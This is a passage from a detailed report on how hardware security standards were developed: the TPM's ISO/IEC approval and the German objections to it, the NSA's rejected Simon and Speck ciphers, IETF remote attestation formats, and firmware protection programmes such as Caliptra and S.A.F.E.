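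China kept its national module. A later Chinese specification for the module refers to the ISO/IEC text for commands and data structures, and adds requirements for SM2. In July 2025, China announced a revision of its national trusted computing standard for servers (Digital Policy Alert, *National Standardisation Administration issued plan for the revision of recommended national standard*, 2025). International approval brought the two designs closer together, but it did not open the Chinese market to foreign chips, and China's restrictions on foreign modules complicated the installation of Windows 11 there.

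### Objections over control and privacy

Richard Stallman, the free software activist, was the best-known early critic of the technology, which he called "treacherous computing". A film service, for example, could demand attestation and refuse any machine whose software it did not accept. The owner could decline to send a report, but would then lose the service. The module's passivity only partly answers this objection, because the pressure comes from whoever demands the evidence.

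Version 1.2 protected owners by requiring them to switch the module on and take ownership of it before use. It also protected their privacy by separating the module's permanent key from the keys that sign its reports. If the permanent key signed every report, companies could compare reports and follow a machine from one service to the next. Instead, the module creates a new signing key, and an outside certificate authority confirms that the key belongs to a genuine module without revealing which one.

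That authority can still link the new key to the machine. Version 1.2 therefore also required direct anonymous attestation, in which the module proves mathematically that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one.

The most detailed objections to TPM 2.0 came from a government that liked version 1.2. The German Federal Government's *Federal Government White Paper on Trusted Computing and Secure Boot* (2012) supported raising the level of IT security, but the government wanted device owners to keep complete control. In October 2014 Germany's national body, DIN (2014), asked for the withdrawal of the TPM 2.0 draft. Its comments said that the 2009 standard met the government's requirements and the new one did not. These were its main complaints:

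- Control. TPM 2.0 divides its keys and permissions into three hierarchies, and one of them belongs to the platform's firmware. DIN objected that the owner did not fully control this hierarchy and that firmware could overrule the owner elsewhere, for example by deleting keys. It doubted whether such machines were compatible with the constitutional right to the confidentiality and integrity of IT systems that a German court had recognised in 2008.

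- Choice. The new module was on when the customer received it, and the manufacturer decided whether anyone could disable it. DIN wanted it completely off until the owner made an informed decision to use it.

- Privacy. Direct anonymous attestation had become optional, so buyers could no longer assume that a module supported it.

- Cryptography. The draft still allowed SHA-1 and set no minimum length for RSA keys.

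- Procedure. DIN argued that the fast route left too little time to examine a much longer and more complex text. It also said that the Trusted Computing Group had not worked openly with subcommittee 27, the part of the joint committee that handles IT security.

Some of these concerns look well founded in hindsight. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, and a later version of the industry's PC requirements made anonymous attestation optional on PCs too. The complaint about control is harder to judge. The Trusted Computing Group argued that the changes would help companies manage their computers remotely. DIN found this implausible, since those companies already own the machines. But an attacker who takes over the owner's operating system can also use the owner's powers, which is one argument for keeping some functions out of the operating system's reach.

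ITPro's *Windows 8 could be NSA Trojan, German government warns* relayed a report in the newspaper *Die Zeit* about German ministry papers from 2012. According to this account, the Trusted Computing Group had rejected German attempts to influence TPM 2.0, while the US National Security Agency (NSA) had been more successful. The account is second-hand and does not identify an actual back door (a hidden way past the security), but it does show how little some officials trusted the process by then.

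As a remedy, DIN proposed a profile, a document that narrows a general standard to one use by fixing its options. A profile for ordinary computers could have guaranteed the owner's control. ISO/IEC instead approved the broad text. According to IEC (2009), the 2009 edition stayed available through 2025 so that users could adapt the new edition to their security and privacy aims. That met a small part of the German request. The flexibility that suited China also worried Germany, because two modules could both conform to the standard yet give their owners very different guarantees.

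### What put the module into PCs

In 2007, two years before ISO/IEC published the first edition of the standard, the US Department of Defense told its agencies to buy new computers with a version 1.2 module where one was available. It repeated the requirement in 2014. Manufacturers that wanted those contracts had a reason to include the module in their business computers, even if other customers had not asked for it.

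Microsoft's rules had a wider effect. The company had helped found the alliance, wrote the reference code for TPM 2.0, and controlled the operating system on most PCs. It first planned to require TPM 2.0 for Windows hardware certification from January 2015, but in December 2014 it made this optional for most machines. From 28 July 2016 it required new Windows device models to include TPM 2.0 and have it switched on, despite the German complaint about default activation. Windows 11, released in 2021, requires the module to run.

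International approval probably also helped, because a government that hesitates to name an American consortium's document in a tender can more easily cite an ISO/IEC number. Microsoft's *Governments recognize the importance of TPM 2.0 through ISO adoption* called the approval a "rare opportunity" for countries to promote commercial use of the technology. But the dates suggest that approval widened an existing market for the module. Apple, which does not depend on Windows certification, has shipped no TPM since 2006 and uses its own incompatible security hardware.

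### Simon, Speck and the memory of Dual_EC_DRBG

The same joint committee rejected Simon and Speck, two ciphers designed by the NSA, after a dispute that lasted three and a half years. Both are block ciphers, which encrypt data in fixed-size pieces, and they suit devices with very little computing power. The NSA began work on them in 2011 and published them in 2013. In autumn 2014 the US national body proposed adding them to ISO/IEC 29192-2, a standard for lightweight ciphers.

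The NSA's motive was partly procurement. Its officials told Reuters that they wanted companies selling to the government to use the ciphers, and that ISO approval would make this more likely (*Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight*). According to Tech Monitor, the standard already contained one cipher from the French company Orange and one from the Japanese company Sony.

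Many delegates remembered Dual_EC_DRBG, an earlier NSA design for a random number generator, a program that produces the unpredictable numbers computers use to make keys. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. The generator calculates sQ from a secret number s and outputs most of the digits of sQ. It then uses sP to make its next secret.

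Whoever chose the points could have arranged that P = dQ and kept the number d. Multiplying the output point by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which reveals the next secret and therefore every later output. The generator drops 16 bits from each output, but the holder of d can recover them by trying about 65,000 possibilities. Nobody knows a practical way to predict later outputs without d, so outside testing cannot show whether someone has it.

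According to Ashur and Luykx's *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*, ISO standardised the generator in November 2005, before NIST did. Documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden in 2013 confirmed many cryptographers' suspicions. iTnews' *NSA backs down in encryption row* reports that the NSA had regarded ISO's approval as a success. Schneier's *ISO Rejects NSA Encryption Algorithms* (2017) quotes a report on budget documents that sought money to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". NIST withdrew its recommendation of the generator after the disclosures.

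Opinion on Simon and Speck cut across the usual alliances. When the group first asked for views, Russia and the United States supported the ciphers, while Norway and Germany objected. Ashur and Luykx recall that an NSA delegate at a meeting in October 2015 called Dual_EC "the elephant in the room" and said the agency had apologised and it was time to move on. Both men took part as experts and were critical of the NSA, so their account of its conduct comes from one side.

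The technical dispute was about the ciphers' security margin, which is the share of rounds (repeated scrambling steps) that known attacks do not reach. Experts asked how the designers had chosen the number of rounds. In 2017 the NSA published an explanation that put the margin at around 30% on average and never below 25%. The NSA also said that one effect might let attacks on Simon reach 50% more rounds in the worst case. When critics applied that figure, the margin of nearly every version of Simon fell to between 12.5% and 27.8%.

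The NSA replied that 50% had been a deliberately cautious upper limit, and changed it to 25%. The correction may have been fair, but the critics could not check it because the agency did not publish its analysis. The NSA stated in writing that it knew of no technique for exploiting the ciphers, but at a meeting in Berlin in October 2017 its representatives refused to say whether they knew of attacks beyond the published ones.

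National bodies voted on three successive drafts, each of which needed about two thirds of the votes for and against:

| Ballot | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65.2% |
| Later in 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68.2% |
| Early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 63.6% |

After the first ballot, the NSA dropped all versions with blocks smaller than 128 bits, although these had been the main attraction for devices with little computing power. The second ballot won just enough support to proceed, but the group judged that substantial objections remained and asked for another draft. Press reports in September 2017 prematurely described a rejection. The decision came in April 2018 in Wuhan, where eight of the 16 countries present voted to cancel the project, four wanted another draft and four abstained. The parent subcommittee later confirmed the cancellation.

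The group said it was not judging the quality of the algorithms. Nobody had published a break of the full ciphers or shown that they contained a back door. They failed because too many countries would not accept the available evidence of their safety.

Seven months later, in November 2018, ISO published two narrower standards that included Simon and Speck, ISO/IEC 29167-21 and 29167-22, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. They cover radio identification tags, small labels that a device can identify at a distance. A different subcommittee handles these tags, and its series offers manufacturers a choice of several ciphers. Its approval did not reverse the decision in Wuhan or make Simon and Speck general-purpose lightweight standards.

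### Designs backed by one state

National origin alone did not decide these cases. American companies led the work on the TPM, yet China and Russia voted for its second edition. Russia also supported the NSA's ciphers, Simon and Speck, at the start, while American allies opposed them. In 2018, subcommittee 27 dropped the two ciphers and issued a hash function standard that included China's SM3.

A better explanation is how much other states had to take on trust with each design. A country that distrusted American cryptography could build a TPM with its own algorithms. Simon and Speck were themselves algorithms, so a country could not substitute its own, and only the NSA knew how it had analysed them. WAPI had earlier faced a similar problem because parts of it were undisclosed. Germany's objections to TPM 2.0 show the limit of this approach, since the freedom to choose ciphers did not settle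 who controlled the machine.

A specification for verifying AI chips would raise both problems. Governments could probably agree to allow several algorithms, as they did for the TPM. Making the manufacturer's root key replaceable would be much harder. If one state promoted the specification to enforce its own export controls, the countries subject to those controls would have reason to ask for more evidence than the NSA was willing to give.

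## A common format for hardware evidence: the IETF's remote attestation work

The TPM standard covers one kind of security chip. Phones, accelerators and processors with trusted execution environments also sign reports about themselves, but each maker designed its own format. A verifier that accepts devices from several makers therefore needs separate software to read each format, separate root keys and a separate way to obtain reference values. If four verifiers each support six formats, programmers have to write 24 translation programs. With a common format, they need to write only ten, one for each type of device and one for each verifier.

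The rented server described earlier only partly avoids this problem, because Intel's service leaves checking the GPU evidence to NVIDIA and the customer has to trust both companies.

In 2019 the IETF set up a working group on the problem, called Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS). Its charter, in IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, mentions existing schemes for TPMs, FIDO login devices and keys on Android phones, but states that there is no interoperable way to handle evidence from different manufacturers. The charter covers formats for evidence, attestation results and reference values, and ways to convey them, but excludes formats for the policies for deciding what is acceptable. For example, the group can standardise how a device reports its firmware version, but whoever runs the verifier still chooses which versions to accept.

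Four of the group's documents matter most for hardware evidence. The architecture and the token format are published RFCs, while the reference value format and the query protocol are still drafts.

### Five roles and two message patterns

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out the vocabulary that the group's other documents use. The IETF published the text as RFC 9334, an informational document and therefore not a standard. Its five authors worked for Microsoft, Intel, Huawei, the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT and a small software firm. The attester, the verifier and the relying party work as in the rented-server example. Inside the attester, one part measures and reports on another. Two further roles supply the verifier with what it needs:

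- The endorser vouches for the attester. This is usually the manufacturer, which certifies the device's signing key. An endorser can also supply facts that the device cannot measure, such as a laboratory's test results.

- The reference value provider supplies the measurements that a healthy device should report.

One organisation can fill several roles. In the rented-server example, NVIDIA is the endorser, the reference value provider and the verifier for its own GPUs. A customer that ran its own verifier would still depend on NVIDIA for the other two roles, although someone else could in principle examine the firmware and supply independent reference values.

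The messages can travel in two ways. In the passport model, the attester sends evidence to the verifier, receives a result and shows it to the relying party, as a traveller shows a passport that a government issued. The rented server, with its token from Intel, follows this model. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which passes it to a verifier, like an employer checking an applicant's references.

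A passport can serve many relying parties and saves the verifier work, but it goes out of date. With a background check, the relying party gets a new judgement for every request, though it has to contact the verifier each time and handle evidence that may identify the device.

### Keeping evidence fresh

A report signed last week may be authentic but useless. RFC 9334 describes three ways to limit the age of evidence.

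- Timestamps. The attester includes the time in its evidence. If the evidence dates from 12:00 and the verifier allows five minutes, the verifier rejects it after 12:05. The device needs a clock that an attacker cannot set.

- Nonces. The rented server uses this method, which does not require the device to have a clock. But a nonce only proves freshness to the party that chose it. Intel chose the one in that example, so the key broker has to rely on the date in Intel's token.

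- Epochs. A server broadcasts a new value at regular intervals, and each device puts the latest one in its evidence. If the value changes every ten minutes and verifiers accept both the current value and the previous one, evidence can be about 20 minutes old. This suits large fleets because nobody has to exchange nonces with each device.

None of these methods shows what a device did after the measurement. Fresh evidence can also come from the wrong machine if an attacker forwards the challenge to a healthy device and presents its answer. In November 2025, Muhammad Usama Sardar, a participant, described replay and relay attacks of this kind to the group, according to minutes published by the IETF (2025). Henk Birkholz replied that replay was a known problem and that the evidence must be tied to the connection that carries it. The key pair that the TEE generates in the rented-server example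 is one way to do this.

### A sample token and what a profile adds

RFC 9334 does not define a message format. Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues (2025), in *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, supply one. Their text is RFC 9711, a Proposed Standard. A token is a list of claims, each with a name and a value, and normally carries a signature. It can be a JSON Web Token, a text format that many websites use for logins, or a CBOR Web Token, a compact binary equivalent. A token from an invented GPU might contain the following claims, with the long values shortened:

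| Claim | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| eat_profile | urn:example:gpu:1 | The profile that the token follows |
| eat_nonce | q7Zt0PmX4LcV | The verifier's random number |
| iat | 1793610000 | The time of issue in seconds since the start of 1970, here 09:00 UTC on 2 November 2026 |
| ueid | AZ4k… | A permanent identifier for this GPU |
| oemid | 99999 | The manufacturer's number in a public registry |
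| hwmodel | WDk | The model, here "X9" in encoded form |
| oemboot | true | The GPU started with software that its manufacturer authorised |
| dbgstat | disabled-since-boot | Debugging functions have been off since the GPU started |
| measurements | SHA-384 hash 5b1e… | The hash of the firmware, for comparison with a reference value |

The permanent identifier helps an owner keep an inventory, but it also lets others track the device, a problem that the TPM's anonymous attestation addresses.

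The standard does not require any particular claim. Two products can both conform to it and still fail to work together. For example, one might send JSON with a nonce and an elliptic-curve signature, while the other sends CBOR with a timestamp and a signature designed to withstand quantum computers. A profile has to settle at least these points:

- whether tokens use JSON or CBOR
- which signature algorithms the verifier must support, and whether tokens are encrypted
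- how the verifier identifies the signing key and obtains its certificate
- which freshness method applies
- which claims are compulsory, and which bytes each hash covers

Germany's national body proposed the same remedy for the TPM. RFC 9711 makes profiles part of the design, and the eat_profile claim identifies which set of rules the verifier should apply. But somebody has to write and maintain each profile. Even the layout of the measurements claim needs its own specification, and the group's draft for it reached version 12 in February 2026.

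### Reference values and how to request them

Reference values need a common format too. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines CoRIM, a format in which manufacturers and others can publish the expected values. For the invented GPU, a signed manifest could list 5b1e… as the value model X9 should report when it runs firmware 4.2.

A manifest can also set a condition, such as a minimum security version number. Many manufacturers give their firmware this number and raise it when they fix a vulnerability. If the manifest requires at least 7, a GPU that reports 9 meets the condition and one that reports 6 does not. The manufacturer can then rule out vulnerable versions without listing each one.

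CoRIM also covers machines whose parts come from several companies. In the draft, the verifier first checks the manifests and converts them and the evidence into a common internal form. It then accepts the reported claims that match reference values, and finally adds endorsed facts whose conditions are met. For instance, a laboratory's certification of firmware 4.2 applies only to GPUs that report that version. The verifier's policy determines whose statements it accepts about each component, so a disk maker cannot vouch for the processor.

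The verifier also has to find the right manifests. *Concise Selector for Endorsements and Reference Values* (Howard, Fossati et al., 2025) proposes a query protocol for this, called CoSERV. The verifier can request keys, reference values or endorsed facts about a device model, a single device or a group of devices. The provider returns the original query with the answer, so the verifier can detect when an untrusted cache has supplied the answer to a different query.

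CoSERV also allows aggregators, which collect values from many suppliers. The verifier can trust the aggregator, or it can request the suppliers' original documents as well and check them. An aggregator saves the verifier from dealing with a dozen companies for one server, but its mistakes can affect everyone who relies on it.

### How long the documents took

| Document | First individual draft | Latest position | Time between |
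|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture (RFC 9334) | 2019 | Published 13 January 2023 | 3 to 4 years |
| Token (RFC 9711) | Second half of 2018 | Published 30 April 2025 | About 6½ years |
| CoRIM | 12 July 2021 | In working group last call, 1 November 2026 | 5 years and 4 months |
| CoSERV | March 2025 | Working group draft under early review, August 2026 | 17 months |

Version 12 of *Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2021) was posted by April 2021 and then waited for the chairs' approval to proceed. It went through ten more versions before it was published nearly 21 months later. Final checks with the authors took up at least the last nine weeks. One of the questions in the RFC Editor's *AUTH48* (2022), an email from that stage, was about the abbreviation RATS.

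The group had planned to submit the token specification for publication by December 2023, according to older IETF milestones. The 85-page document came out 16 months later, after 32 working group versions. Final editing alone moved its date from January to April 2025.

CoRIM is the clearest example of which stages take the most time. Birkholz, Smith and colleagues (2021) posted the first version of *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* in July 2021, and the working group's first version followed about 14 months later, in September 2022. The group then worked on it for almost 38 months before last call began on 27 October 2025, which was 22 months later than planned. Working group last calls often last two weeks, but this one was still open just over a year later, when version 12 appeared shortly before the IETF's November 2026 meeting. By then CoRIM had been a working group document for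 nearly 50 months. ISO/IEC would have cancelled a project that took this long to reach the final-draft stage, even with an extension.

One reason is the document itself, which is 162 pages long. In August 2025 Michael Richardson, the volunteer who prepared Birkholz and colleagues' draft for review, wrote that it was needed and well designed, but also long and "quite complex/tedious". Some participants had worried that the draft did not cover their uses, though he attributed this to differences in terminology. The group later set a March 2026 milestone for splitting the draft to make it more readable, but version 12 is still a single document.

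The text also kept changing. In July 2025, the editors asked for last call while presenting additions such as ranges of whole numbers and a way to describe how a machine's parts fit together, according to the meeting minutes (IETF, *RATS Agenda*, 2025). The October version that went to last call added more features.

A shortage of reviewers added to the delays. In November 2025 the chairs said they wanted to clear documents that had waited too long, and asked for volunteers to guide three of them. The operations review of CoRIM took 64 days because one reviewer declined and a second did not respond. The third reviewer raised only minor concerns (Fioccola, 2026). The same few people also do much of the writing. Birkholz co-authored 11 of the 13 group drafts that the IETF listed in April 2026, and Thomas Fossati co-authored seven.

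In November 2025, Giridhar Mandyam of the chip maker AMD asked whether the working group and the steering group could review CoRIM at the same time, since products already depended on it. Kathleen Moriarty, one of the chairs, refused, arguing that reviews in the normal order reduce the risk of blocking objections at the end. The normal order may well save time overall, but other work has to wait. In March 2026, *IETF125 Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) WG Meeting* (Moriarty and Smith, 2026) listed a draft on converting evidence formats as waiting for CoRIM to finish last call.

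CoSERV moved faster at first. Paul Howard of Arm asked for adoption on 23 July 2025, and the group's first version appeared 68 days later, after a three-week call for opinions. Andy Draper had asked whether CoRIM already did the job. Howard answered that CoRIM is a format for stating values and CoSERV lets a verifier request them, and Draper said he would support a mechanism for that. The role of aggregators, which RFC 9334 does not mention, was harder to settle. Sardar asked about it in July and by November wanted it removed, while Fossati wanted to keep the option for users. Howard and his co-authors posted version 7 in July 2026, a year after the adoption request, but the draft had not yet reached last call. An IETF specialist on web protocols reviewed it in August (Pardue (2026), in *Early Review of draft-ietf-rats-coserv-07*).

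### A dispute over the group's scope

At the July 2025 meeting, Liang Xia presented a draft that would combine attestation with agreement on an encryption key. One of its uses closely resembled the key release in the rented-server example. Fossati called the work very interesting and pointed to existing software that did something similar.

Yaron Sheffer objected that key management is a specialised field and that he could not find it in the group's charter. He said the group should change the charter before taking it on. Moriarty did not disagree. Mike Ounsworth added that RATS was not a cryptography group, and that it could borrow a method from another working group but should not design its own. Ned Smith, the other chair, replied that existing key agreement methods did not include attestation, and that the charter allowed the group to define protocols to fill such gaps. Ounsworth suggested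 asking the area director to rule on the question.

The charter's wording supports Sheffer's objection. It allows new protocols if existing ones cannot securely convey evidence and results, and agreeing on a key to release some other secret is a different task. But the objection was not conclusive, because Smith could have answered that secure conveyance itself requires keys.

In November, Xia's co-author Jun Zhang asked RATS to adopt the draft. By then, related work on attestation in TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, had moved to a new working group called SEAT, and Moriarty asked why this draft should come to RATS. The draft was not among RATS's adopted drafts in April 2026. *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) Architecture* (Ritz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed a general framework for tying evidence to a connection.

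The objection that stopped Xia's design was about scope, and such an objection can succeed even against a sound proposal. The authors then have to find another group or persuade the IETF to widen a charter. Arguments about scope can also continue after a group adopts a draft. The group has adopted a draft on hardware security modules, devices that store valuable keys for banks and others. Such a module describes itself, with no separate part to measure it. In November 2025 Dave Thaler, a co-author of RFC 9334, questioned whether the draft was in scope. Ounsworth, one of its authors, complained that the group had already argued about its terminology many times over the past year.

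### Who uses the formats

Chip makers and cloud companies started using CoRIM long before it was finished. *rats* (2025), a summary of the July 2025 meeting, names AMD, Google, Intel and Oracle as early adopters. Yogesh Deshpande, one of the editors, told the meeting that AMD and Google provided manifests to their customers. NVIDIA uses the format to share reference values for its networking processors. Arm has profiles of both EAT and CoRIM for its confidential computing architecture. A list of drafts from the IETF (2026) describes an Intel profile that also uses both.

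These profiles reduce the benefit of a common format. Intel's, for example, adds Intel-specific measurement types. A general verifier can read the outer structure with shared software but still needs Intel-specific code to interpret the contents, so the reduction from 24 pieces of software to ten is a best case.

Veraison, the main open-source verifier for these formats, supplies software components for building verification services. It supports CoRIM and has experimental support for CoSERV. According to Howard's November 2025 slides, *CoSERV*, Veraison's server can answer CoSERV queries from its own database or by contacting NVIDIA's and AMD's existing services. The customer's software then has to work with only one interface, while the manufacturers keep their own.

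Manufacturers' evidence formats persist in the same way. AMD's and Intel's processors sign reports in binary layouts that each company defined, and Amazon's Nitro system has its own attestation document. To accommodate such formats, the IETF published RFC 9999 in July 2026. It defines a common wrapper for attestation messages, with a label that identifies the type of message inside, so existing protocols can carry an old format unchanged. The recipient still needs software that can interpret the contents.

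The format for attestation results is less settled than the format for evidence. The group's draft for a common result format takes its trustworthiness scale from another draft, which had expired by March 2026. A relying party that uses several verifiers may therefore still have to interpret each one's results separately.

Companies that use drafts early also have to keep up with changes. At an IETF hackathon in July 2026, developers reworked all the CoSERV components in Veraison, partly because of incompatible changes to Arm's EAT and CoRIM profiles. In his assessment of CoRIM, Richardson identified a further weakness: nearly all its implementers were also its authors. Because they already knew what they meant, their success is weak evidence that an outsider could build a compatible product from the text alone. The IETF does not require this to be tested before a draft becomes a Proposed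 Standard, but Richardson thought the draft would benefit from another implementation.

Adoption of CoRIM may come from companies whose customers demand the format. At the July 2025 meeting, David Black said that the Open Compute Project's specification for solid-state drives used CoRIM, and that the drive maker Solidigm would be the first of many to adopt it. A supplier that wants to sell drives to the large data-centre companies behind that specification has a reason to implement CoRIM even if the IETF has not finished it.

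## Firmware protection: from a NIST guideline to Open Compute Project requirements

The big data-centre companies whose demand may spread CoRIM have also set requirements for the firmware in the equipment they buy. These requirements are based on SP 800-193, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), a non-binding NIST guideline for manufacturers and for buyers planning their purchases. By January 2026, the Open Compute Project had built on it to produce a list of minimum requirements for servers, accelerators and other equipment.

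Firmware needs special attention because old flaws in it can survive for a long time. When NIST released the guideline, it noted that a device may rarely or never receive a firmware update during its lifetime. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes one such flaw in EDK II, the open-source project on which most server firmware is based. The company's researchers found it with the help of an internal AI model, and Anthropic warned that the fix could take months to reach machines in use.

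### Protect, detect and recover

The guideline sets three requirements for firmware. Suppose an intruder with administrator rights on a server tries to replace the firmware of its baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart and repair the server remotely.

- Protect. The controller installs an update only if it carries the manufacturer's valid signature, and the hardware blocks every other way for software to write to the memory chip that holds the firmware. The intruder can't produce the signature, so the original firmware stays in place.

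- Detect. The intruder might get around this protection by attaching a programming tool directly to the memory chip. When the controller next starts, its root of trust checks the firmware before running it and finds that the signature does not match.

- Recover. The root of trust replaces the altered firmware with a good copy from protected storage. Without this step, the company would have a safe server that did not start.

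These demands can conflict. Suppose the backup is version 6 and the manufacturer fixed a serious flaw in version 7. Restoring the backup would bring back the flaw, but a rule against old versions would reject the only copy available. The owner therefore has to keep the backup up to date as well.

The firmware company AMI describes three levels of compliance. A platform, meaning the server's hardware and firmware together, is "protected" if all its critical devices meet the rules on roots of trust and protection. It is "recoverable" if they can all detect and repair corruption, and "resilient" if they meet every rule. One weak device can therefore lower the level of the whole server. AMI's *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience* notes that the protection rules cover graphics processors, drives and network controllers as well as the main start-up firmware.

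A server could meet all three requirements without proving anything to an outsider. It could also contain a flaw like the one in EDK II, because a signature identifies who issued the code but doesn't show that the code is safe. The Open Compute Project's later documents address both gaps.

### A root of trust for every device

Microsoft (2018) presented Project Cerberus, a security component for servers, at an Open Compute Project summit the same year. It said the component provided protection, detection and recovery that server hardware had lacked. The Open Compute Project's security group then wrote specifications that any manufacturer could follow. According to Korolov (2020), version 1.0 of the specifications came out in November 2020, about two and a half years after NIST's final guideline, and the chip makers Kameleon and Xilinx were among the first to support it.

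The Open Compute Project gave one root of trust to the server as a whole and another to each attached device. A server with eight GPUs, two network cards and four drives would have 15.

1. Each of the 14 devices verifies the signature on its own firmware and checks that the signer is on a list that the server's owner has approved.

2. The server's main root of trust does the same for the firmware that starts the processor.

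3. The main root of trust asks each device to identify itself and report its measurements.

4. It compares the answers with the owner's policy on which measurements are acceptable.

5. The server usually has to attest to the data centre's management system before it can reach important parts of the network. The group left this step to the Trusted Platform Module and its existing protocols.

Steps 3 and 4 add attestation to NIST's demands, but the evidence is mainly passed between components inside the server, and the owner sets the policy. The release also included a list of threats and a conformance checklist for vendors to fill in. From 2021, the group planned to award bronze, silver and gold badges. A vendor could claim bronze by issuing its own conformance statement, but for gold it also had to publish the root of trust's firmware as open source. A buyer who doubted a bronze vendor's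 statement would still have had to arrange an audit.

### Caliptra, a shared design inside the chip

The 2020 specifications set out what a root of trust had to do and let each manufacturer design its own. The Open Compute Project later said that the security properties of such designs were inconsistent across the industry, and that extra parts on the motherboard made up for differences between chips. A cloud company using chips from six manufacturers might have to examine six designs, some of them secret.

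In October 2022, Microsoft and other companies introduced Caliptra, a single design that all of them can use. It includes the specification, circuit logic and firmware. A chip maker builds Caliptra into a processor, GPU or drive controller, where it supplies the chip's identity and measures its firmware. The CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* page states that the code is open source under the Apache 2.0 licence. The alliance, part of the Linux Foundation, hosts the code, and the Open Compute Project publishes the major versions of the specification.

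Caliptra ties a chip's keys to its firmware with a scheme called DICE. In simplified form, the chip has a secret U that never leaves it. At start-up, Caliptra measures the first piece of changeable firmware and calculates K = F(U, m), where m is the measurement and F is a function that is impractical to reverse. The chip uses K to produce the signing key for that firmware. If someone alters the firmware, m and the signing key both change, so the altered version cannot sign reports as the original, even on the same chip.

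AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project and make up its technical committee. According to the CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a slide presentation, the committee decides major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, or three of the four companies if each has one vote. Anyone may attend meetings or contribute code after signing a licence agreement. Other participants include AMI, ASPEED, Axiado, Marvell and Nuvoton (CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* promotional page).

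The consortium finished version 1.0 in April 2024. Chips with version 1.0 hardware can run the changeable firmware from versions 1.1 and 1.2, so early adopters can receive some later improvements. Version 2.1 followed in October 2025 and added signatures and key exchange designed to withstand quantum computers, with protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use or timing, according to the CHIPS Alliance (2025). It also included L.O.C.K., a system for managing drives' encryption keys, which Microsoft developed with Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm. By August 2026 the developers were working on version 2.2, which adds a USB connection for loading firmware at start-up (CHIPS Alliance (2026)).

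Products have taken longer. When version 1.0 was finished, Dark Reading (2024) reported that the first chips would reach the market in 2026. The CHIPS Alliance's version 2.0 specification lists commitments to put Caliptra in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and in AMD's server chips, but these are plans for product families, not chips on sale. Axiado has built Caliptra into a control chip for servers and demonstrated it on platforms with AMD's Genoa and Turin processors, though Caliptra is in Axiado's chip and not in the AMD processors. NVIDIA helped found the project, but none of these announcements includes a commitment to use the design in a particular NVIDIA GPU.

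Outsiders can look for mistakes in Caliptra's open code, but they can't see from it whether a factory built the published circuit or whether the chip maker connected it correctly to the rest of the chip. One partial remedy is an audit, described in Tetrel's *Open Compute Project*, that companies undergo before using the Caliptra trademark.

### S.A.F.E.: outside reviews of firmware

Cloud companies used to hire their own auditors to look for flaws in suppliers' firmware. In *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework*, published on Microsoft's website, Bryankel (2023) explained that each audit benefited only the company with access to it, and that device makers faced overlapping demands. Microsoft and Google worked with the Open Compute Project on a shared process, the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.), which launched in October 2023.

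The device maker commissions the review and chooses the reviewer from an approved list. It must also join the Open Compute Project and its programme for suppliers, and reviewers pay fees to take part. To limit conflicts of interest, the Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023) bars reviewers that are controlled by a company they audit or affiliated with a firm that sells vulnerabilities. New reviewers serve a year's probation, and the project can suspend or remove a reviewer whose work or allegiances raise doubts. Reviewers still depend on device makers for business.

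A review has one of three scopes, each more demanding than the one before:

- Scope 1 covers the design and source code, including secure boot, leftover debugging functions and passwords written into the code.

- Scope 2 adds the boundaries between parts of the device, such as those around a trusted execution environment.

- Scope 3 adds physical attacks. The reviewer may, for example, disturb the power supply to make the chip skip a security check, or measure its emissions to discover a key.

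In *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, NCC Group reviewers Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) give examples of what reviews at the deeper scopes can find. One device had an unclear boundary between the main system and a new trusted execution environment, so an attacker could use one to exploit the other. On another device, a short period of testing showed that physical interference could plausibly defeat secure boot.

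The maker first receives a detailed, usually confidential report and can fix the problems before the reviewer checks again. The public gets a signed short-form report and a document describing the scope. The short-form report identifies the firmware by its hash and lists each remaining vulnerability with a brief summary and a severity score. The maker can hold back a finding while it prepares a fix, typically for up to 90 days. A verifier that receives the same hash in a device's evidence can look up the report automatically. In the IETF's terms, the reviewer acts as an endorser.

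A maker can claim S.A.F.E. endorsement once a review is complete and the report is published, even if the report lists unsolved problems. A reviewer can refuse to issue a report if the maker withheld too much information. However, Kondziela and colleagues state that nothing from a review becomes public unless the maker asks for it, so a maker can keep embarrassing results private. Published reports may therefore give too favourable a picture of the industry.

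The Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* page gives no total for products reviewed. The first examples, in 2023, were AMD's MI300X accelerator, for which AMD made a prototype report, and a drive from SK hynix. Caliptra also went through security assessments. AMI (2025) reported reviews of two of its firmware products in 2024, Aptio Community Edition and MegaRAC Community Edition, and described itself as the only independent firmware vendor with such approval. A product count would be hard to interpret because the framework requires a review of every production version of the firmware. If a server maker modifies AMI's code, for example, the modified firmware has a different hash, which AMI's published report does not cover.

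### S.O.L.I.D. and its requirements for accelerators

Buyers still had to decide for themselves what counted as a good result. The Open Compute Project addressed this with S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices). Hummel (2026) set out version 1.0 in *Requirements* on 27 January 2026. Under S.O.L.I.D., a product must undergo a S.A.F.E. review, and its short-form report, which the maker could otherwise withhold, must be public.

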